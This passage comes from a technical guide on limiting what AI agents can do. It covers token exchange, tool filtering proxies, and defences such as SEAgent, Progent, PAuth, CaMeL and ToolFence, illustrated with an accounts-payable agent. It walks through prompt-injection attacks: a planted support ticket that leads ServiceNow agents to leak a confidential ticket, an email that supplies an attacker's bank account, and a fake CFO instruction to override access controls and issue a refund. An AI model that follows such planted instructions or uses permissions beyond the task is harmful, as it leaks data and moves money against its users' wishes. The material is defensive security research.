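Scopes can't rule out harmful sequences of permitted calls either. *Bounded Agents* (2026) gives the example of a token that permits both reading documents and sending email, with no way to forbid using the two together.

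*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes SUDP, a proposal that binds the user's approval to a standard description of the operation. In the payment workflow, the clerk would approve one payment to one supplier, and the approval would not work for any other payment.

### Agents that recruit other agents

An agent can also borrow authority from another agent. The agent discovery feature in ServiceNow's Now Assist finds a suitable agent when the first one can't finish a task alone. AppOmni found that agents on the same channel joined the same team by default, and that publishing an agent made it discoverable to the others. Both language models that customers could choose supported the feature. Many administrators didn't realise that their agents could work together.

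Aaron Costello, who also found BodySnatcher, tested this with two agents that only an administrator could use. One sorted support tickets, and the other could read and change records. Costello then created an ordinary user who could write tickets but couldn't read other people's, and planted instructions in one of that user's tickets. When the administrator had the first agent process the ticket, it called the second, which copied a confidential ticket into the user's own. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout. In other tests, planted instructions led agents to give a user the administrator role or to email records out of the company.

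Each permission check passed because the agents ran with the rights of the administrator who started the task. Nothing checked the rights of the person who wrote the text. The overlap rule would have helped only if the agent that changes records had narrower permissions of its own.

ServiceNow replied that the behaviour was intended, and it updated its documentation. That is a fair description of the software, but a customer who never chose these defaults had no reason to look for the warning. AppOmni's main advice uses settings customers already have:

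| Setting | What AppOmni found | Safer choice |
|---|---|---|
| Execution mode of each tool | An autonomous tool acts without review | Use supervised mode for tools that change records or send email |
| `sn_aia.enable_usecase_tool_execution_mode_override` | False by default; if true, one autonomous tool makes all of that agent's tools autonomous | Leave it false |
| Team | Agents on one channel share a team | Create a separate team for each task |
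| Discoverable | On when an administrator publishes an agent | Turn it off for agents that no other agent needs |

Putting agents in separate teams limits which other agents a misled agent can call, but it doesn't stop planted text from misleading it. An agent that reads strangers' tickets should not share a team with one that can change user accounts.

ServiceNow's *Implement access control in Now Assist AI agents* describes another limit, role masking, which restricts the roles an agent can use when it runs as the user who invoked it. Masking doesn't apply to agents that run under their own fixed account, so the customer has to keep that account's roles narrow. The next component in a chain checks the identity the previous one ran under. If that was a fixed account, the original user's limits may no longer apply.

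### Keeping the user's identity along the chain

Token exchange can preserve those limits. Suppose a salesperson asks a helpdesk agent about a supplier, and the helpdesk agent asks the accounts agent. At each step, the calling agent exchanges the token it received for one addressed to the next service. The token that reaches the accounting server would include these fields:

```json
{
  "sub": "sales-0417",
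  "act": {
    "sub": "accounts-agent",
    "act": { "sub": "helpdesk-agent" }
  },
  "aud": "https://accounting.example.com/mcp"
}
```

The accounting server can now refuse to show the salesperson a supplier's bank details, although it would give those details to the same agent when it acts for a clerk. The log also shows which agents took part.

Recording the chain doesn't narrow anyone's access. *Bounded Agents* stresses that standard token exchange doesn't calculate a smaller set of permissions at each step. The company has to add a rule to its login service that lets each exchange remove scopes but never add them. Some of the designs in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* enforce such a rule with cryptography. Another, SAGA, separates permission to contact an agent from permission for the requests that follow, so finding the accounts agent would not be enough to use it.

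Token exchange would not have stopped Costello's attack. The administrator really was the user, so even a perfect chain of tokens would have recorded the administrator at every step and omitted the person who wrote the ticket.

### Managing access centrally

In ordinary Model Context Protocol (MCP) authorisation, each employee approves each server. A company with fifty clerks and ten servers could need 500 approvals, and when someone leaves, it has to undo theirs one by one. MCP's *Enterprise-Managed Authorization* describes an optional extension that moves the decision to the company's identity provider, the service employees use to log in to all their work software.

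The clerk logs in to the platform once. The platform asks the identity provider for a signed statement that this clerk may use the accounting server, and the provider checks the clerk's groups and roles before issuing it. The accounting server's authorisation server validates the statement and exchanges it for an ordinary access token. *Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant* (Parecki, McGuinness and Campbell, 2026), a draft internet standard built on token exchange, defines the statement.

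Model Context Protocol's announcement, *Enterprise-Managed Authorization* (2026), reports that the extension became stable in June. Okta was the first identity provider to support it, and Claude, Visual Studio Code and seven services, including Atlassian and Figma, had also added support. Both the client and the server have to support the extension, so a company should check that its own products do before relying on it.

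Central control lets an administrator withdraw a departing clerk's access in one place. The accounting server doesn't check each call with the identity provider, so a token it has already accepted may work until it expires, even though the documentation describes the withdrawal as immediate. This is another reason to keep token lifetimes short.

The extension also removes the consent page for each server. Employees no longer see a prompt they might approve without reading, but the administrator's policy matters more, because one mistake in a group setting can connect hundreds of people to a server they don't need. Servers may match an employee to an older account by email address, so a company that reassigns addresses could give a new clerk a former clerk's access. Once the server has linked the account, it is safer to match on the stable user identifier.

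### Rules that follow the data

Tokens identify users and agents, but they don't record where an agent's instructions came from. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with SEAgent, a form of mandatory access control, in which an administrator sets rules that programs can't change.

SEAgent labels each tool, agent and reference database with properties such as whether its content is trusted and how sensitive its operations are. While the agents work, ordinary code records every call, result and message between them in a graph. Before a tool runs, the code checks the path that led to the call against the rules, then allows the call, blocks it or asks the user. One rule blocks a sensitive write if unfiltered content from an outside source came earlier on the path. Another blocks an untrusted agent from reaching a sensitive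 tool, even through a trusted agent.

SEAgent clears the agents' context and the graph after each request. If a later request needs earlier data, SEAgent restores that data along with its origin, so the rules still apply to any planted text it contains.

The researchers compared SEAgent with an undefended agent and with IsolateGPT, an earlier defence that runs tools in isolation from one another:

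| Test | No defence | IsolateGPT | SEAgent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success, AgentDojo overall | 39.14% | 0.82% | 0% |
| Attack success, AgentDojo banking tasks | 51.39% | 2.08% | 0% |
| Correct tool calls, API-Bank tasks with two tools | 79.27% | 37.32% | 71.34% |
| Correct tool calls, API-Bank tasks with three or more tools | 63.43% | 37.25% | 67.91% |
| Harmless tasks flagged, API-Bank with three or more tools | Not applicable | 5.88% | 5.13% |

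SEAgent also blocked every attack in a second benchmark, InjecAgent. Rewording an attack won't change these decisions, because the rules ignore its wording. The results depend on correct labels, which a language model proposed and people checked. The researchers also assumed that the tools were trustworthy, so these results don't cover poisoned tool descriptions or malicious plugin code.

There is less evidence for calls between agents. No large benchmark existed, so Ji and colleagues tested SEAgent on the confused deputy problem with a case study in which an untrusted browser agent asked a trusted agent to unlock a door. SEAgent blocked the call. In their larger tests with several agents, they measured speed and task success with the rules switched off.

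SEAgent allows any call that no rule matches, so an attack can get through if a rule is missing. Costello's attack could have done so, because the ticket was in the company's own system and the rule against planted text covers only outside sources. For that rule to apply, the owner would have had to label the tool that read tickets as an outside source with unfiltered content. `get_supplier` needs the same label, because its records can include suppliers' own text.

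Strict labels can also block legitimate work. SEAgent flagged two harmless tasks in API-Bank because the agent had read Wikipedia before updating a health record or booking an appointment. The researchers suggest labelling Wikipedia as trusted, but anyone can edit it, so this label would let an attacker's text through.

The accounts agent would run into this problem every day. `read_mailbox` returns unfiltered text from outside and `start_payment` is a sensitive write, so the standard rule would block every payment that began with an emailed invoice. An exception for that path would make the agent useful again but would also let malicious emails reach the payment tool again. SEAgent's rules can match patterns in a call's arguments, but they can't look up a purchase order to check the amount.

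## Limiting which tools an agent can see and call

An owner can prevent many harmful calls by taking away the tools a job doesn't need. The owner can tell the model not to use those tools, leave them off the list the model receives, or use ordinary code to block calls to them.

### Telling, hiding and refusing

An instruction not to use a tool is easy to add, and models often follow it. *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (Leong, 2026) tested 15 models with a system prompt that forbade deletion and text planted in the agent's memory that called for it. The models called the delete tool in 1.76% of 7,500 trials. In a test without the ban, one planted text worked in all 150 trials on GPT-4.1-mini, and also had a 100% success rate on GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The two tests used different planted texts, so the ban may not explain the whole difference. Leong has also withdrawn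 several claims from the paper's first version, which is a reason for caution about the numbers. Even a rate below 2% is too high for a tool that releases payments, because an attacker can keep sending emails.

Hiding a tool keeps its description out of the model's context, so poisoned text in the description can't affect how the model uses other tools. But a hidden tool may still accept calls. The server mcp-server-kubernetes, which lets agents manage clusters of machines, had three settings that its documentation described as access controls. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-46519* (2026), the server applied them when it listed tools but not when it ran them. Any client that knew a tool's name could call it, even if the owner had chosen the read-only setting. The flaw is rated 8.8 out of 10 for severity, and version 3.6.0 fixes it.

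Refusing calls in code closes that gap. On its own, however, it leaves every tool description in the model's context, where poisoned text can still do harm, and the model may waste turns on calls that cannot succeed. A platform should therefore both hide tools and refuse calls, but if it can do only one, it should refuse calls.

### Uppala's experiment

*Prompts Don't Protect* (Uppala, 2026) compared two ways to limit an agent's tool use: an instruction to the agent, and a proxy, which is a program between the agent and its tools. The test used 507 tools modelled on services such as Stripe, GitHub and Slack, each labelled with a domain such as payments or analytics. In each of 200 adversarial tasks, the most relevant tool belonged to a domain the agent was not authorised to use. In one task, someone claiming to be the chief financial officer told an analytics agent to override the access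 controls and refund $5,000.

Each model did the tasks under three conditions. In the first, it received all the tools from both domains, 71 to 182 in total, with no guidance. The second added a system prompt that listed the authorised tools by name and forbade all others. In the third, the proxy removed the unauthorised tools before the model received the list. The unauthorised invocation rate is the share of tasks in which the model chose a tool from the forbidden domain. A separate test measured how often the models completed legitimate requests:

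| Measure | Condition | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised invocation rate | No guidance | 66.0% | 48.5% | 68.5% |
| Unauthorised invocation rate | List in the prompt | 4.0% | 37.0% | 11.5% |
| Unauthorised invocation rate | Proxy | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Legitimate requests completed | No guidance | 73.6% | 59.3% | 16.4% |
| Legitimate requests completed | List in the prompt | 77.9% | 60.7% | 19.3% |
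| Legitimate requests completed | Proxy | 82.1% | 48.6% | 18.6% |

The instruction helped Llama a lot but Qwen only a little. On tasks that implied the forbidden operation without naming it, Qwen chose a forbidden tool 52% of the time without the list and 58% with it. False claims of authority worked best on Haiku, succeeding 96% of the time without guidance and 22% with the list. An owner can't tell in advance how well a model will follow such a list, and changing the model could change the result.

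The zeros follow from how the proxy works. The forbidden tools were not on the list, and the proxy checks each call again before forwarding it, so a call to a forbidden tool fails even if the model invents or remembers its name. Any model would score zero, so only the rates in the prompt condition measure how the models behave. The zeros would change only if the proxy had a bug, the labels were wrong or the agent could reach a tool by another route.

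Those rates may be higher than they would be in normal use. Two of the three models are small and old, and the main test forced every model to choose a tool. Uppala also ran 100 requests that the authorised tools could not satisfy and let the models decline. With only the list in the prompt, Haiku made no tool call in 99% of cases, Qwen in 35% and Llama in 13%. Under the proxy, the figures were 99%, 86% and 29%. Haiku's 11.5% in the main test may therefore be largely due to the forced choice. Uppala tried only one wording of the instruction, and a different one might have worked better.

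The test of legitimate work used 140 requests, and the models were again free to decline. The proxy didn't block any authorised call the models attempted, but Qwen completed fewer requests when the proxy was in use. Uppala attributes such differences to the change in the tools each model could choose from. An owner should therefore retest ordinary tasks after shortening a tool list. Haiku completed fewer than one in five requests under every condition, so its results are weak evidence of how much filtering hinders legitimate work.

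The proxy took a median of 1.5 milliseconds to filter the list, and 99% of requests took less than about 4.4 milliseconds. Most of that time was spent on the database lookup. A model usually takes between half a second and thirty seconds to respond, so a user would not notice the delay. Uppala measured this on a single machine, and a busy network would add more delay.

The proxy also has to trust the service that issues the agents' tokens and the registry that stores the tools' labels. If an attacker can relabel a payment tool as analytics, an analytics agent can use it. Filtering also lets through a malicious description on an authorised tool, so plugins still need to be reviewed.

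### A policy for the accounts agent

Uppala's proxy uses attribute-based access control, in which code compares labels on a tool with the labels a role may use. For the accounts agent, the company can write such a policy in a few lines:

```yaml
default: refuse

tools:
  mail/read_mailbox:          [mail-read]
  mail/send_email:            [mail-send]
  archive/lookup_invoice:     [invoice-read]
  accounting/get_supplier:    [supplier-read]
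  accounting/update_supplier: [supplier-write]
  payments/start_payment:     [payment-start]

agents:
  accounts-agent: [mail-read, mail-send, invoice-read,
                   supplier-read, payment-start]

callers:
  clerk:             [mail-read, mail-send, invoice-read,
                      supplier-read, payment-start]
  nightly-schedule:  [mail-read, invoice-read,
                      supplier-read, payment-start]
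  purchasing-system: [invoice-read, payment-start]
```

The agent does not have `supplier-write`, so nobody can change a bank account through the agent. The policy includes the server name as well as the tool name because two servers may offer a tool called `search`. The company should choose the server names itself, since the Model Context Protocol specification warns that server-provided names may not be unique.

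The same function can filter the list and check each call:

```python
def permitted(agent, caller, tool):
    needed = TOOLS.get(tool)
    if not needed:
        return False                  # the policy doesn't name this tool
    held = AGENTS.get(agent, set()) & CALLERS.get(caller, set())
    return needed <= held             # every attribute, not just one

def list_tools(agent, caller, available):
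    return [t for t in available if permitted(agent, caller, t.id)]

def call_tool(agent, caller, tool, arguments):
    if not permitted(agent, caller, tool):
        log_refusal(agent, caller, tool)
        raise UnknownTool(tool)
    return forward(agent, caller, tool, arguments)
```

The platform takes `agent` and `caller` from verified credentials. The function requires the agent and caller to have every attribute on the tool. Uppala's proxy shows a tool if the role matches any one of the tool's attributes. That would be risky here because someone with only `supplier-read` could use a tool labelled with both `supplier-read` and `supplier-write`.

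Suppose the clerk asks what the company owes on invoice 4471. The platform identifies the clerk from the login session and gives the model five tools, leaving out `update_supplier`. The model proposes `archive/lookup_invoice`, which needs `invoice-read`. Both the agent and the clerk have it, so the platform forwards the call.

Now suppose the nightly schedule starts the agent, and an email contains an instruction to send other suppliers' bank details to an outside address. The model's tool list doesn't include `send_email`, but the email includes the tool's name, and the model proposes the call anyway. The tool requires `mail-send`, which the agent has but the schedule does not, so the platform refuses the call and records who requested what.

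If the model calls a tool it is not allowed to see, the code replies as if the tool did not exist. This reply gives the model less reason to retry with different arguments. MCP treats an unknown tool as a fault in the request, and a client does not have to pass such faults to the model. If the model is allowed to see the tool but the call is refused, a short explanation may be more useful, because the model can then continue with the rest of the task.

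The company can also separate read access from write access. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, GitHub does this for its own agentic workflows by using a read-only tool server and a separate job, with its own permissions, to make any changes. A gateway controls which tools the agent can see.

### Why a role is too broad for one task

If the same email had arrived while the clerk was using the agent, the call to `send_email` would have gone through. The clerk sometimes needs to send email, so the role always allows it, even when the clerk is only asking about an invoice. A role has to cover everything the job might require, but a single task needs only a small part of that.

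An agent can misuse even a narrow permission. Leong tested a monitor that ran outside the model and blocked every deletion beyond a token's scope. A program with a valid token still caused deletions within that scope in 31 of 42 trials.

Hagverdiyev (2026), in *Compromise Is Not Consequence*, measured the effect of matching an agent's permissions to its task. The experiment covered 128 scenarios involving files, calendars, email and payments, with five small models running locally. After a model had read planted text, the researcher recorded its next request and submitted that same request under several sets of permissions, so the results could not differ because the model behaved better in one test than in another.

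The models made 2,054 requests outside their tasks. With a broad token, 1,649 of them ran, and the rest failed for other reasons. The rate of harmful execution under this token ranged from 8.9% to 37.8% across models. With permissions limited to the task's actions and resources, none of the out-of-task requests ran, and the service did not refuse any permitted request. The requests were identical in every condition, so the models were equally misled, but the narrower permissions prevented the damage.

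After each refusal, the model got one more decision. Qwen3 4B always continued safely, while Mistral 7B did so in just over half of cases. None of these further decisions led to harm, but a safe decision could be to give up, so the results don't measure how many tasks the models finished.

Hagverdiyev wrote each task's permissions by hand. A company can't do that for every request a clerk types, so it needs a system that turns requests into policies automatically. Progent and PAuth do this in different ways.

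### Progent

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that checks every tool call against rules for the current task. Each rule names a tool, allows or forbids it, and can set conditions on its arguments. Progent applies forbid rules before allow rules and blocks any call that matches no rule. By default, it responds to a blocked call with a message that explains the refusal and tells the agent to continue with the task. It can instead stop the agent or ask the user.

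A language model writes the first policy from the user's request and the list of tools, before the agent has read any outside text. If the clerk asks the agent to pay invoice 4471, the policy might be:

```text
allow lookup_invoice when invoice_number == "4471"
allow start_payment  when invoice_number == "4471"
```

The policy may need to change as the agent gets new information. After a tool call, the model first decides whether an update might be needed, without seeing the tool's result. If so, it reads the result and proposes a new policy. An SMT solver, a program that checks whether a set of logical conditions can all be true, then looks for any call that the new policy would allow and the old one would not.

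If there is no such call, Progent applies the update automatically. After `lookup_invoice` returns a supplier and an amount, for example, the second rule might become:

```text
allow start_payment when invoice_number == "4471"
                     and supplier == "S-208" and amount == 1840
```

If an email leads the model to propose a rule that allows `send_email`, the solver detects the new permission and Progent asks for approval. The model therefore can't give the agent new powers unless the approver agrees. But a narrower policy can still be wrong. For example, if the invoice plugin returned a false amount, the new rule would require the agent to pay exactly that amount.

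In tests with GPT-4o, Progent cut the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0% on AgentDojo, a benchmark of agent tasks with planted instructions, and from 70.3% to 3.9% on a second benchmark, ASB. The agents completed about as much useful work as before. Progent gave similar protection with other agent models. With Claude Sonnet 4, the attack success rate was already lower and fell from 6.8% to 0.5%.

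In those tests, Shi and colleagues approved every request for more permissions, to represent a careless user. The low rates therefore depended on the policy-writing model, whose updates usually didn't add the tools the attacker wanted. On AgentDojo, 2.5% of attacks succeeded when the first policy was fixed for the whole task, and none succeeded when a careful person checked the first policy and each new permission. Only 6% of updates requested new permissions, so the person would have little to review.

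*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI*, a 2026 review of such defences, objects that Progent's guarantees are only as good as its policies, and that an update based on malicious tool output may loosen those policies. The solver identifies when an update loosens a policy, but somebody still has to judge whether the task needs the change. Progent also can't stop an attack that uses only permitted calls, such as a false review that persuades an agent to book the attacker's hotel.

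A company can add fixed rules that apply to every task. Progent checks these first, and they override the task's own policy. This suits prohibitions, such as never letting the accounts agent call `update_supplier`. Fixed permissions need more care. If a company always allows `get_supplier` because it only reads data, the agent can read every supplier's bank details during any task, even one whose own policy would block the call.

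### PAuth

Progent checks calls next to the agent, whereas PAuth, which Sharma, Jiang and colleagues (2026) propose in *Beyond OAuth*, has each tool's server independently work out which calls the user's task requires. They argue that OAuth scopes, however narrow, can't limit an agent to those calls. A scope can permit transfers up to $500, but a user who asked an agent to pay $100 has not agreed to pay $499. The right amount may also depend on information that isn't available when the user consents.

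In their main example, a user asks the agent to check a Citi credit card and, if the balance is above $1,000, to pay a quarter of it from a Chase account. The user signs the text of this request, so the agent can't alter it, and each bank receives a copy. A language model at Chase translates the task into a short program in a restricted language. Ordinary code then extracts the parts that determine the transfer, which the researchers call a slice:

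```text
let balance = Citi.getBalance(my card)
assert balance > 1000
Chase.transfer(from my account, to my Citi card, balance / 4)
```

When the agent asks Citi for the balance, Citi returns the figure in a signed envelope that also records how Citi obtained it. The agent attaches the envelope to its request to Chase. If the balance is $1,200, Chase accepts a payment of $300 to the Citi card. Chase asks the user before paying $301 or paying any other recipient. The user approves the task once, without having to approve each call, and the permission ends with the task.

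Sharma and colleagues tested PAuth on 100 tasks, most of them adapted from AgentDojo, and on 634 calls that departed from those tasks by changing an amount, using another tool or skipping a condition. PAuth stopped all 634 calls and asked the user about them. With the original wording, 71 of the 100 tasks ran without questions. The other 29 left something out or referred to a file or message for the details. After the researchers rewrote the vague tasks, all 100 ran without questions.

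Translating each task cost between $0.002 and $0.038, depending on the model, and each server involved has to make its own translation. The researchers wrote the 634 calls themselves, assuming that an attacker already controlled the agent, so the results depend on a correct translation but not on how well any agent resists planted text. Four models produced correct programs for every task they tried, though only GPT-4.1 tried the full set.

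The server's model reads only the user's task and the tool definitions, so an attacker's email does not reach it. If its program still breaks the rules of the restricted language after three attempts, PAuth authorises nothing. The researchers argue that other mistakes will nearly always block a legitimate call, because a wrong rule is very unlikely to match the account number an attacker wants. This argument is convincing for a wrong account or amount. But if the translation drops a condition such as "if the goods have arrived", the server would accept, without warning, a payment the clerk did not want.

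PAuth suits precise requests, such as a clerk asking the accounts agent to pay invoice 4471 for a stated amount. "Pay the invoices in the mailbox" is too vague, because the details are in emails whose contents the payment server can't predict. The agent could first read the emails and rewrite the task with each supplier and amount for the clerk to sign. The nightly scheduled run would still need fixed rules, because nobody is available to sign.

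PAuth also assumes that each server reports its own data accurately. If the invoice plugin signs a false amount, the signature is still valid and the payment still matches the task. Every participating server needs PAuth's software, or a trusted proxy that runs it for the server, and each one receives the full text of the task. Progent needs changes only on the agent's side, so a company can use it sooner. With either system, the company should keep its fixed limits, since a clerk can also ask for something the company doesn't allow.

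### Keeping the policy current

An approved server may add tools later. If the accounting server starts to offer `export_suppliers`, the platform hides the tool and refuses calls to it until an administrator has reviewed it, because the policy does not list it. A rule such as `accounting/*` would allow the new tool automatically, so the policy should list tools one by one. Refusing unlisted tools by default won't catch an old tool whose behaviour has changed under the same name. To catch that, the platform has to compare the tool's definition with the reviewed copy.

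The administrator should also choose each tool's attributes. Servers can annotate a tool to describe its behaviour, such as whether it only reads data, but the Model Context Protocol specification tells clients not to trust these annotations unless they trust the server. If the platform relied on them, the publisher of a malicious plugin could label a tool that deletes records as safe and have the platform grant it to everyone.

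Permissions also build up over time. Every few months, the company can compare the policy with the log of calls and remove permissions nobody has used. It should ask the team first, because some jobs run only at the end of the year. The company can also review the log of refusals. If clerks keep getting the same refusal during ordinary work, their role is probably missing a permission. A sudden refusal just after the agent has read an email is more likely to be a sign of an attack.

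A platform may cache a server's tool list to avoid requesting it each time. The server's `ttlMs` field sets how long the cached list stays fresh, according to Model Context Protocol's *Caching* (2026) page. If the value is 300,000 milliseconds, the model could keep receiving a tool for up to five minutes after an administrator withdraws it. A change notification invalidates the cached list immediately, but only for clients that receive notifications. The platform must therefore check each call against the current policy, not the cached list.

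A second field, `cacheScope`, specifies who may share the copy. A server that returns different tools to callers with different permissions should mark the list `private`. If it marks the list `public` by mistake, a gateway can send the finance director's tool list to a clerk. The specification requires servers to control access to each tool separately, so the clerk's calls should still fail, but the clerk's model would have received tool descriptions not intended for it.

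Under the July version of MCP, a server's tool list can no longer vary from one connection to another, according to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026). A platform that wants a shorter list for one task must filter the list itself or request a token with fewer scopes. If it filters the list, it should save the full version and filter it again for each task, so that one task's tools don't carry over into the next.

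## Checking arguments and where their values came from

A clerk asks the accounts agent to pay invoice 4471. The agent opens the supplier's email, which contains a line about a change of bank, and proposes this call:

```json
{
  "tool": "payments/start_payment",
  "arguments": {
    "supplier": "S-208",
    "invoice_number": "4471",
    "amount": 1840,
    "account": "ACCT-7731"
  }
}
```

The payment workflow described so far takes no account number, because it pays the account in the supplier's record. Suppose the company has since added an optional `account` argument so that a clerk can pay a new account that staff have confirmed by telephone but not yet entered in the record. This time the number came from the email, which an attacker wrote.

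The tool policy allows the call because both the agent and the clerk have `payment-start`, and a list of allowed tools contains only names, not arguments. Li, Cao and Xiao (2026), in *ToolFence*, call this within-tool hijacking, where the attacker keeps the tool the user wanted but changes an argument. On AgentDojo, a defence that limits the agent to tools relevant to the request stopped many attacks that needed an extra tool but did noticeably worse when the attacker only changed an argument.

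### Four checks on one payment

Ordinary code can check more than the name of the tool. Each check below needs more information than the one above it:

| Check | Example rule | What the code needs | The attacker's payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Types and ranges | The amount is between 0 and 5,000, and the account number has a valid format | The call | Passes |
| Relations between arguments | The invoice belongs to this supplier, and the amount is no more than the purchase order | Company records | Passes |
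| Sequence of calls | `lookup_invoice` runs first, and one request leads to one payment | A log of earlier calls | Passes |
| Source of each value | The account number comes from the clerk or the supplier's record | A record of where each value came from | Refused |

Type and range rules take little effort and catch many plain mistakes, such as a negative amount. They don't catch this attack, because the attacker has a real bank account with a valid number. The relation rules would catch an inflated amount, but this attacker didn't change the amount. The code can't require the account to match the supplier's record either, since the argument exists for accounts that are not yet in that record.

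Sequence rules catch harm that is not visible in any single call. *Trident* (2026), which describes a defence for agents whose tasks depend on what they read, gives the example of several payments that each stay under a cap but together exceed it. These rules would miss an attacker's payment that follows one lookup and is the only payment in the run, because an honest run has the same sequence.

The source check stops the call because `ACCT-7731` appears in the email but not in the clerk's message or the supplier's record. The platform refuses the call or holds it for a person to confirm. If the clerk had typed the same number, the call would have been identical and the platform should have allowed it. The platform therefore has to record where each value came from separately from the call. It can't rely on the model to report this, because an email that misleads the model about the account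 number can also mislead it about who supplied the number.

If suppliers rarely change banks, the company could remove the `account` argument again, which would leave nothing to check. It can't remove the recipient of an email or the amount of a payment, so it still needs a way to track where those values came from.

The simplest way to check where a value came from is to search for it in the clerk's message and the company's records. This works well for a long account number but poorly for an amount such as 100, which could appear anywhere. SEAgent's rule on outside text is too broad here because it would block every payment that began with an emailed invoice. CaMeL instead labels each value separately.

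### How CaMeL works

In 2023 Simon Willison proposed splitting an agent between two models. A privileged model has the tools but never sees outside text, and a quarantined model reads outside text but has no tools. *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) explains how researchers at Google DeepMind found a flaw in this design and built CaMeL to fix it. The flaw is that an email can make the quarantined model return the wrong address, which the privileged model then uses without seeing it.

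Suppose the clerk writes, "Pay the invoice in S-208's latest email." In CaMeL, the privileged model sees this request and the tool definitions, and writes the whole plan as a short program in a restricted form of Python:

```python
email   = read_mailbox(supplier="S-208", latest=True)
number  = ask_reader("Find the invoice number.", email, InvoiceNumber)
account = ask_reader("Find the account to pay.", email, AccountNumber)
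invoice = lookup_invoice(number)
start_payment(supplier="S-208", invoice_number=number,
              amount=invoice.amount, account=account)
```

The model finishes the plan before anything opens the email, so the email can't add a step to it. An interpreter, which is ordinary code, then runs the plan line by line. At each `ask_reader`, it gives the email to the quarantined model, which must return a value of the stated type. The attacker's text may well make that model return `ACCT-7731`.

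Meanwhile the interpreter labels every value with its source. `email` came from the mailbox, so `account`, which the reader derived from it, gets the mailbox label too. `"S-208"` came from the clerk. Before `start_payment` runs, the interpreter calls a policy function the company wrote for that tool. The function finds the mailbox label on `account` and refuses the payment or asks the clerk, whether or not the email looks suspicious.

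According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), a label also lists who may read the value. A company could mark suppliers' bank details as readable only by the accounts team, and `send_email` would then not send them to anyone else.

*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) proves, for a formal model of such labels, that changing untrusted data can't change any value that passes a test for being trusted. This guarantee covers values, but an email can still influence what happens in other ways. For example, if the plan is to pay at once when the supplier offers a discount, the email can determine whether that branch runs. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) points out that the email can choose only between branches the plan already has.

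Information can also leak through the branches a plan takes. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) shows that labels which follow data but ignore branches are not enough for every plan. It also shows that an attacker who sees the arguments of refused calls can learn private data from them, while revealing only the refused tool's name is harmless. A platform's refusal log should therefore be as private as the data the agent handles. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) adds that loop counts, errors and delays can each reveal something about a secret value.

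CaMeL makes agents slower and less able to complete ordinary tasks. When Li and colleagues ran it on AgentDojo with Qwen3-max, no attack succeeded, but the share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 66.3% to 43.1%. On a subset of 200 tasks, it took almost 13 times as long as the undefended agent. They were testing a competitor to their own system and used one model for both of CaMeL's roles. Tallam and Miller, of the security firm SentinelAI, report a 67% completion rate for CaMeL on AgentDojo, so the drop in completed tasks probably depends heavily on the model.

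### ToolFence and permitted sequences

ToolFence keeps the usual loop, in which the model chooses its calls as it goes, and checks each call against rules it wrote beforehand. A separate model, the compiler, reads only the user's request and the tool definitions that the company has reviewed. For a clerk who asks to pay 1,840 to S-208 for invoice 4471, it might produce this permission:

```text
tool:           start_payment   one use
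supplier:       S-208           from the clerk's request
invoice_number: 4471            from the clerk's request
amount:         1840            from the clerk's request
account:        ACCT-2045       from the supplier's record
```

For each argument that matters, the compiler either fixes an exact value from the request or a trusted record, or requires a value that a particular tool returned during this task. It leaves other arguments unrestricted. Accepting a tool's result is useful when the clerk doesn't know the amount, but as with Progent, a false amount can still get through.

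ToolFence enforces the order and number of calls with a Petri net. A Petri net has places, which hold tokens, and transitions, which represent actions. An action can happen only when the places that feed it hold the necessary tokens. It uses up those tokens and may put new ones elsewhere. In ToolFence, tokens carry data, and each transition tests that data against a condition.

The payment permission becomes a single-use token. When the agent proposes a payment to `ACCT-2045`, the payment meets the condition, and ToolFence reserves the token before releasing the call. A successful payment uses up the token, so repeating it fails. A payment to `ACCT-7731` does not meet the condition. The email's contents go into a separate evidence store, and nothing in that store can create a permission.

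If the compiler left out a step that the task turns out to need, another isolated model can review the proposed call and add a permission. Li and colleagues tested the system on Llama 3.3 70B under attack. Agents completed 44.3% of tasks with the full system and 35.8% without these added permissions. When the researchers switched off the argument checks instead, the attack success rate rose from 5.1% to 24.0%.

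ToolFence had the lowest or joint-lowest attack success rate in all 15 combinations of benchmark and model that the researchers completed. With Qwen3-max, the rate fell from 21.2% to 0% on AgentDojo and from 38.1% to 6.1% on MCPTox, the benchmark of poisoned tool descriptions. AgentLAB was much harder because its attacks spread their text over several records that the agent reads during a long task. There, the rate fell from 76.3% to 29.4%.

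### Rules over history and a boundary around the tools

Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, present a system first known as PCAS and now called FORGE. It works with an existing agent and keeps a graph of every message, tool call and result, with links from each event to the earlier ones that could have influenced it. Before a call runs, FORGE tests it against rules in Datalog, a language for drawing conclusions from facts. In the rules below, `:-` means "if" and a comma means "and":

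```prolog
Deny(a) :- Payment(a), Account(a, v), not Approved(a, v).

Approved(a, v) :- Account(a, v), UserRequest(q), contains_identifier(q, v).
Approved(a, v) :- Supplier(a, s), SupplierRecord(s, v).
```

FORGE would deny a payment if its account number appears neither in the clerk's request nor in the record of the supplier named in the call. These rules adapt ones that Palumbo and colleagues wrote for AgentDojo, where it was easy to leave gaps. A rule that checks the destination can't test a blank one, so they added another rule for missing values. When a request doesn't name a file, such as "delete the largest file", FORGE works out which file is meant from the list the agent read. But if the agent deletes that file and reads the list again, a different file is now the largest, and the rule would let the agent delete that one too. The researchers therefore made the rule refuse the call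 if any list in the context has a different largest file.

*If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (Millstone, Akidau and colleagues, August 2026) describes a program between the agent and its tools that inspects requests and replies. The program can narrow a search, remove records or fields from a reply, mask text and hold a call for an outside decision. The data owner sets the maximum access in one policy, and the agent's builder can reduce that access in a second policy but can't increase it.

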